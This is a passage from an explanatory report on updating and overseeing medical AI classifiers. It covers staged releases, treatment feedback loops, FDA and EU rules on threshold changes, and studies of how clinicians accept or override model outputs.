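To compare the two versions, the team only needs to confirm the diagnoses of patients on whom they disagree, which can save work. For every 1,000 patients, the versions disagree on 74, of whom nine are diseased and 65 are healthy. The other patients don't affect the difference in cases found or in false alarms.

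The way those 74 patients are diagnosed can bias the comparison against the new version. The old version flags 27 of them, who go for tests as usual. Only the new version flags the other 47, and their doctors don't know this. If these patients have no further tests, the seven who have the disease may be recorded as healthy. The new version would then appear to lose two cases and gain none. An expert should therefore review the 47, and someone must decide before the trial begins when to tell a patient's doctor about a worrying score from the new version.

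Only live use, not silent running, can show how doctors would react to the new output. They might ignore it or rely on it too much.

### Staged release and the way back

A staged release starts with one ward or hospital and extends to others if the results are acceptable. If the order is random, the wards still waiting form a fair comparison group. Otherwise, the first ward may be the one with the most enthusiastic staff, which would bias the comparison.

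An unusual number of flags is the earliest warning of trouble, because diagnoses can take months. The new version in the example should flag about 270 of every 1,000 patients, or about 54 of the first 200. Chance alone would rarely take that count below 35 or above 73, so a count outside that range is a good reason to stop and investigate. The team should agree on such limits, and on who can stop the release, before the new version is used on the first patient.

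The team should store each version of the model with its threshold, its maybe region and the code that prepares the data, and restore them all together when going back to that version. Restoring the model alone isn't enough, because a threshold of 0.10 may mean something different on the old version's scores than on the new one's. Each patient's record should show which version produced the score, so that staff can find patients who may need a second look after a faulty update.

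The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version, and how users will see which version produced an output. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model, such as one with a changed decision boundary, and tell people if the new result differs in a way that matters clinically.

Reverting to the old model doesn't always solve the problem. If a scanner update has changed the images, the old model will perform poorly on them too. Running the old version silently for a few weeks after the switch helps to identify the cause. If both versions suddenly flag more patients, the data have probably changed. An increase in the new version alone suggests a problem with the model.

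### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

Once a classifier is in use, its outputs affect the records used to train the next version. Suppose 100 patients have a blood result that indicates a 40% risk of serious illness. The classifier flags all 100, doctors treat them, and the treatment prevents 30 of the 40 expected cases, so only ten patients are recorded as becoming seriously ill.

In those records, 90 of the 100 alerts count as false, even though they led to treatment that protected 30 people. If the team retrains the model without accounting for treatment, patients like these get a score of about 0.10. At a threshold of 0.20, they no longer trigger an alert, so the next 100 go untreated and 40 become ill. Retraining on that group alone would raise the score back to 0.40, and the cycle could begin again. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective had similarly learned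 from the outcomes of treated patients, but in that case doctors had treated them without an alert.

A diagnostic classifier can create the opposite problem. In the main example, 19 of the 750 unflagged patients are diseased. If none of the 750 has further tests, the records may list them all as healthy, and retraining on those records will reinforce the classifier's mistake of treating diseased patients as healthy. Testing a random 250 of these patients would find about six of the missed cases.

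To address the treatment loop, the team can keep records from before the alert existed, and note when each alert appeared and what treatment followed. Adding treatment as a feature doesn't solve the problem if every high-risk patient received it. Withholding the alert from a few patients at random would provide untreated patients for comparison, but this is acceptable only where doctors don't already know that the treatment works.

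### Learning from patients near the threshold

Researchers can also compare the outcomes of patients whose predicted risk is just above the threshold with those of patients just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold get the treatment. For patients at that level of risk, this comparison is almost as reliable as a randomised trial. It is called a regression discontinuity design, and the usual version assumes that the model and threshold never change.

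Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extended the design to models and thresholds that do change. The quantity they want to estimate is

effect at risk r = average of (outcome with treatment − outcome without it) among patients whose risk is r

Updates complicate this because earlier patients' results change the model, which then determines who gets treatment later. The researchers therefore calculate the risk score each patient would have had under every version of the model. After one update, each patient has two scores. Two patients are comparable if their scores are similar to each other's under both versions, even if one came before the update and the other after.

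The method first fits the link between these scores and the outcome, separately for treated and untreated patients. It then predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment and averages the differences, giving the most weight to patients whose current score is close to r. Moving the threshold can even help, because the records then contain both treated and untreated patients at the same risk. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

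The researchers tested the method in simulations of programmes to prevent heart disease. In one, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients to preventive care. The threshold stayed at 0.10 for the first 400 patients, then changed after every 100 and settled at around 0.18. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised the chance of attending by 24.0 percentage points (confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8); the true figure was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the model changed. In a simulation with repeated recalibration, it estimated an effect of 0.132 (confidence interval 0.039 to 0.225). The true effect was 0.090, which was within the interval.

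Across 2,000 repeats of each simulation, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives. It has not yet been shown to work on real patients. It also assumes that early and late patients come from the same population, which may be hard to meet because hospitals often update a model when their patients have changed. The design also fails if clinicians adjust a patient's data to push the score across the threshold. Finally, it measures the effect of assigning a treatment, and if doctors often override the model, that effect will be smaller than the effect of receiving the treatment.

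Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend a warm-up period before the first update, small changes from the previous values, and few updates. Otherwise, the threshold may shift with random variation in the latest patients. Their method also gives hospitals a practical reason to keep every old version of the model, since they can't calculate a patient's score with one they have deleted.

### What the FDA expects when a device changes

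In the United States, the rules depend on whether the classifier counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

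Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so classifiers for mammograms and chest X-rays are devices. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is likely to be exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than commands, and shows the basis for its output clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate it. Software for time-critical decisions is still regulated, but the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". A model that uses blood tests to suggest a follow-up appointment might therefore be exempt, while a sepsis alarm probably isn't. For exempt software, a hospital's own tests may be the main check on a new threshold.

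The FDA's current guidance on advance plans for changes to devices dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

Under the December 2024 text, a manufacturer following a plan sets the pass mark before testing. If the new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. Users should learn what has changed and how the device now performs.

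In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so the change needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, a plan that specifies labels from three radiologists would probably not cover an update that used labels from only one.

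Changing a threshold can require approval, as retraining can, because it alters sensitivity and specificity. The guidance is not binding, but releasing a significant change outside an approved plan can break the law.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. It doesn't give them a right to retrain the model or move its threshold.

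These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm COBALT gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, reports that the political agreement on the law, reached in May, confirmed that AI medical devices can be high-risk under the Act as well as subject to the EU's device regulations. The industry association MedTech Europe says the European Parliament had wanted a single set of requirements, but the member states' governments prevailed.

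The arrangement may change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of the device regulations that would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's product list. Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, don't apply directly to products in that section. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes the move. The Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote in December.

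### Who may move the threshold

Whether a hospital can change the threshold of a classifier it has bought depends largely on what the manufacturer allows. Some products let users choose between tested settings. Others have a fixed threshold, and a hospital that wants a different one should ask the manufacturer, as the Scottish breast-screening service did.

| Change | Who can normally make it | What it requires |
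|---|---|---|
| Going against the output for one patient | The clinician | A clinical reason, preferably recorded |
| Choosing a setting that the manufacturer provides | The hospital | A local test and a record of the change |
| Moving a fixed threshold in a purchased device | The manufacturer | An approved plan, or an assessment of whether the change needs new approval |
| Retraining a purchased device | The manufacturer | The same |
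| Changing exempt software in the US | The hospital or the supplier, depending on the contract | The hospital's own tests |

A hospital that alters a device by itself may take on the manufacturer's responsibilities under Article 25 of the AI Act. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning one that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Choosing a threshold within a range the manufacturer has already tested would not normally count, but moving it far outside that range might.

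Hospitals that expect to adjust a classifier should settle the terms before buying it. The contract can specify which thresholds the hospital may choose, who tests them on local patients, and how quickly the manufacturer must respond if the number of flags suddenly rises. Clinicians can then decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra case detected, while the manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the device is safe at the settings it offers.

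## What happens when clinicians accept or override the model

A hospital that can't retrain its classifier or move its threshold can still let its doctors decide whether to follow each output. This protects patients only if doctors can tell which outputs to reject. Experiments suggest that they often can't, and that they both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones.

### Comparing the pair with the better partner

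Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

For the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the human-AI pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

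The same team's 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and its figures were 0.64 and −0.23. The older analysis matches medical classifiers more closely because the new one excluded simple predictive models. The two analyses share few studies, so their agreement strengthens the finding. However, results in the new analysis varied widely between studies, and AI agents did almost all of its searching and data extraction, with small human checks.

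The average also combines gains and losses, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports separately from the 2024 data. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Evidence from medicine alone is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, using the model raised scores by 4.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is a poor guide to the effect at any one hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140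 studies, found that most reported benefits but usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

### How many errors a clinician has to catch

A little arithmetic explains why the better partner matters so much. Suppose that the model is right for a share a of patients, and that the clinician keeps a share r of its right outputs and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is

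a × r + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than the model's own accuracy only when

c > (1 − r) × a / (1 − a)

If a model is right 90% of the time and clinicians reject 5% of its right outputs, they have to correct more than 45% of its wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time and they reject the same share of its right outputs, they have to correct more than 95% of its wrong ones. Clinicians who improved on an earlier model's accuracy can therefore make a better model less accurate without changing their behaviour.

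In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a program to help diagnose autism were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected more than a third of its correct suggestions. If those rates held in general, any program that was right more than 52% of the time would be more accurate alone than with these clinicians. Some of the gap between the two rates may be due to the program making its errors on harder cases.

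Chen (2025), in *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, found the same order with specialists. Eight radiologists assessed 75 MRI cases for prostate cancer, first on their own and again after seeing the AI's prediction. On average they did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. A few did better than the AI once they had its help. Chen also calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same human and AI answers. It would do at least as well as the AI alone, so part of the radiologists' difficulty was knowing when to trust their own opinion.

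### Overriding a formula

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians with simple statistical formulas. Clinicians who could see a formula's conclusion and override it tended to do worse than if they had always followed it, because they made too many exceptions.

Meehl had earlier described a kind of exception that should lead people to override a formula. A formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and this one is so decisive that nobody has to weigh it against the other evidence. A medical equivalent would be a flag for appendicitis in a patient who has already had their appendix removed.

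Most reasons for an override are weaker than that. In the example with 1,000 patients, the classifier flags 250 at a threshold of 0.10, and its errors add up to 340 units when a miss counts as nine false alarms. If a doctor cancels 50 of the flags, each for a solid reason, and 48 of those patients are healthy, the total falls to 310 units. A second doctor also cancels 50, and so has the same override rate of 20%, but relies on vague impressions that are no better than chance. About 16 of these patients have the disease, and the total rises to about 450. Cancelling a flag reduces the expected total only if the patient's risk is below 10%, so more than 45 of the 50 patients have to be healthy for the total to fall.

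Some physicians now argue that supervising AI may do more harm than good. In a JAMA article summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to outperform supervised AI at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. Their main evidence includes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a median score of 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

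Written cases favour the model in one respect, because the physician has no information that the model lacks. On a ward, doctors may know things that the model doesn't, as the emergency doctors did with bleeding patients. The JAMA article's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where everything relevant is in the record. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

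### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

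Experience helped, but the best readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The effect may differ in size in a clinic, where errors are usually rarer and the readings affect patients.

A missing warning can also mislead doctors. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI program's marks. On the cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. Patients just below a threshold are at particular risk, because a doctor may read "not flagged" as "healthy". In the main example, 19 of the unflagged patients have the disease.

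The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so the bias may have little to do with machines.

Clinicians' reported trust in a program is a poor guide to whether they accept its wrong recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones.

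### Ignoring right outputs

Clinicians can also give a good model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", or underweighting the AI's output. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident. When the prediction was uncertain, it made decisions worse.

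The same group can both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and an average hides this. In the pilot study's account of earlier work, 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more often than wrong advice but relied mostly on their own judgment. Relying on their own judgment protects patients from the model's errors but also deprives them of some of its correct advice. A hospital needs to find out which mistake is more common among its own staff, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, telling doctors to be more sceptical would help the readers in the mammogram experiment but probably harm the 227 radiologists' patients.

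### What override records can reveal

To tell the failures apart, a record needs the model's output, the clinician's decision and a later diagnosis that depends on neither.

| Output | Clinician's decision | Patient turns out diseased | Patient turns out healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Accept | Both right | Accepted a wrong output |
| Flag | Override | Ignored a right output | Corrected an error |
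| No flag | Accept | Accepted a wrong output | Both right |
| No flag | Override | Corrected an error | Ignored a right output |

Many hospitals would have only the first two columns. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, which 389 radiologists read before and after a health system introduced an AI program. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

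That difference may arise because positive results are wrong more often when a disease is uncommon, and not because radiologists trust negative results more. The researchers cite published tests in which programs of this kind had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 scans show an embolism. Such a program would flag 132 of them along with 119 healthy patients, and miss 18. A perfect radiologist would reject 47% of the positive results and 2.4% of the negative ones. By this rough standard, rejecting 16% of positives could be too few, though the hospitals' program may have been more accurate than those in the published tests.

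Radiologists rejected 30% of positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may have learned when the program was right or begun to defer to it. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difference, a program raises 1,000 flags a year, 100 of them false. Doctors reject 300 flags in the first year, including 90 of the false ones.

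| | Flags rejected | False flags caught | Right flags rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |
| Second year, doctors have learned | 120 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Second year, doctors reject less of everything | 120 | 36 | 84 | 148 |

The override rate is identical in the last two rows. Total errors fall in both because most of the flags are right, but doctors who merely reject fewer flags accept 64 false ones instead of 10. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent diagnosis, which the radiology records lack for most patients because the diagnoses come from the radiologists' own reports. Patients' death rates barely changed after the program was introduced, which is reassuring, but they are too imprecise a measure to show which case applies.

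Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the program was right. In some cases, a radiologist diagnosed an embolism that the program had not detected, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days. The radiologist and the program both found no embolism in 54% of these new scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably ordered it for those they were worried about.

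Differences between radiologists may be the most useful part of such records. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none. Those who hovered over a moderate share of the alerts (26%) agreed with 91% of positive results, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% agreed with 81%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged were passing over the alerts while the most engaged were checking them, so very different behaviour can produce the same agreement rate. A hospital could ask a panel to re-read a random sample of accepted and rejected cases, without seeing the program's output, to find out whose judgement is better.

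### The mortality alerts

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) had an outcome to compare with doctors' answers to a model's alerts. Their health system used the model to find hospital patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care with them. An alert appeared when a patient's score reached 25%, and the doctor could agree or disagree. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7%. They disagreed more often when patients were younger, were less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses, such as COVID-19.

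The researchers compared two ways of narrowing the group down to those who would die within 30 days. They either kept only the patients whose doctor had agreed with the alert, or ignored the doctors and raised the threshold to 50%. Both methods had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57, hardly better than chance. Using the doctors' agreement gave higher sensitivity, but lower specificity and overall accuracy.

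These figures look worse than they are because the comparison included only patients the model had already flagged, which left out the easy cases that both doctor and model would rate low-risk. In the main example, the classifier's AUC likewise falls from 0.88 for all 1,000 patients to 0.72 among the 250 it flags at the 0.10 threshold, although the scores are the same. The study therefore doesn't show how well doctors would pick out dying patients from a whole ward. It also compares doctors' agreement with the score but doesn't test the two together, which would show whether doctors have information that isn't in the score.

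A yes-or-no answer that is yes 84% of the time can't separate patients very finely. The hospital could ask doctors for more than whether they agree, such as their own estimate of the risk.

Sensitivity may matter more than accuracy for this alert, because a conversation about goals of care does little harm to a patient who survives, while a patient who dies without one has lost the chance. Doctors who agreed with the alert were also much more likely to document such a conversation, refer the patient to palliative care or change resuscitation instructions. Agreement may have prompted these steps, or doctors may have agreed because they were already planning them. The steps could also explain part of the link between agreement and death, since a patient who declines resuscitation is more likely to die within 30 days.

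### Loss of skill

Overriding a model requires a clinician who could have made the decision without it. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs mark suspicious spots on the live video. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, the marks raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

A study of four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the same kind of program was introduced. It covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the program arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after (the confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

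The doctors may have come to rely on the marks, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The study also doesn't show whether any loss lasts. Patients might still be better off overall if the program is nearly always on. The loss would matter most when the program fails, because c in the formula above would be lower just when the hospital depends on the doctor as the only check. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says there is no established remedy yet, according to Scientific American, but a hospital can measure the problem by having doctors assess some cases without the program and comparing the results over time.

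### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest remedy is to make clinicians record their own answer first. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) compared this with other arrangements in four medical tasks. In the usual arrangement, the doctor sees the AI's advice along with the case. In another, the doctor decides first and can revise after seeing the advice. In a third, which they call displacement, the doctor never sees the advice. If the AI and the doctor disagree, a second doctor, unaware of the disagreement, reads the case, and the majority answer among the three is final.

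Displacement was the most accurate method for MRI (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For ECGs, showing the advice immediately was the most accurate (82%). Judging first and then revising was not the most accurate for any of the four.

Displacement can work well for the same reason that a majority vote improves labels. If each doctor and the AI are right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in about 90% of cases, and the clinic needs the second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens in 32% of cases. Showing both doctors the AI's advice would make their errors overlap, which would lose much of this gain. But displacement also uses more of doctors' time, so part of its advantage comes from the extra reader.

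Chen's results don't support having radiologists make their own diagnosis first either. In a follow-up study of 100 cases, the radiologists saw the AI's prediction without first recording their own diagnosis, and they did better than before. But they had also received feedback on their earlier performance, which could explain the improvement.

### Hiding doubtful outputs and adding explanations

If uncertain outputs do harm, the software could hide them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, with 259 clinicians who made diagnosis and treatment decisions for written cases of hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw wrong predictions. When the software hid those predictions and showed that it was abstaining, accuracy recovered to 64%.

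The type of error changed, though. Compared with having no AI, clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A maybe region therefore needs clear wording, such as "the model cannot assess this patient", and a team should check whether reviewers miss more disease in the cases that fall there. The study's confidence intervals were wide, and a real system would also hide some correct predictions.

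Explanations are a more popular safeguard. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Deliberately biased models, such as one that was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The highlights sometimes marked parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

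*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that clinicians should practise with deliberately wrong recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis is more favourable to explanations, since people gained more from AI that gave them (p = 0.002). The two findings are compatible because an explanation may help people accept a good output without helping them reject a bad one, and most outputs in most experiments are good. The studies with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

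### Training, feedback and warnings

General education about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. One group received seriously wrong advice on half of its cases and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse.

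Practice with the particular model may work better. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024), 16 therapists used a program that assessed the movements of stroke patients. Before starting, they could explore similar past cases and see where the program had been right and how far other therapists had agreed. They then made the right decision more often than when they had only a list of important features for each case. The training data came from 15 patients, so the similar cases covered a narrow range.

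Feedback on outcomes is the obvious way to learn when a model fails, but researchers have hardly studied it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants this feedback, and none varied it at random. Many of the disappointing results for human-AI pairs may therefore come from people who had no chance to learn when the model fails.

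The best evidence for a remedy comes from a randomised trial of warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also learned ChatGPT's general accuracy and saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Half of the advice was wrong, so there were far more errors to flag than there would be on most wards. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, even a good warning light would produce many false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore it.

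### Giving clinicians control

Clinicians might use a model more sensibly if they could question or adjust it. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The program plots a patient's risk over time and lets doctors open the data behind each risk factor. Doctors reported a lower workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence (p = 0.018) when using it. Among the eight clinicians in the accuracy analysis, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619).

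Greater confidence without greater accuracy could be harmful, because a confident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague. It could also be harmless if the doctors were right to be confident, and the study is too small to tell which. Senior doctors challenged the program's reasoning and took slightly longer, while junior doctors used it to organise their own reasoning, so an average for both groups may not describe either.

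AICare lets doctors inspect the model but not change it. Letting them change it might make them more willing to use it. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), participants who were not clinicians were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting formula if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Greater willingness helps when the formula is better than the person's own judgement and does harm when it is worse. Being able to make corrections may also have affected how doctors saw the ear-image model, since those who corrected it were more impressed by it than the engineers were.

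A hospital that gives clinicians a threshold slider or a curve editor could test the tool on past cases with known outcomes. Clinicians would review these cases before and after adjusting the model, and the hospital would count how many right outputs they keep and how many wrong ones they correct. It should not judge the tool by how often clinicians accept the model after adjusting it.
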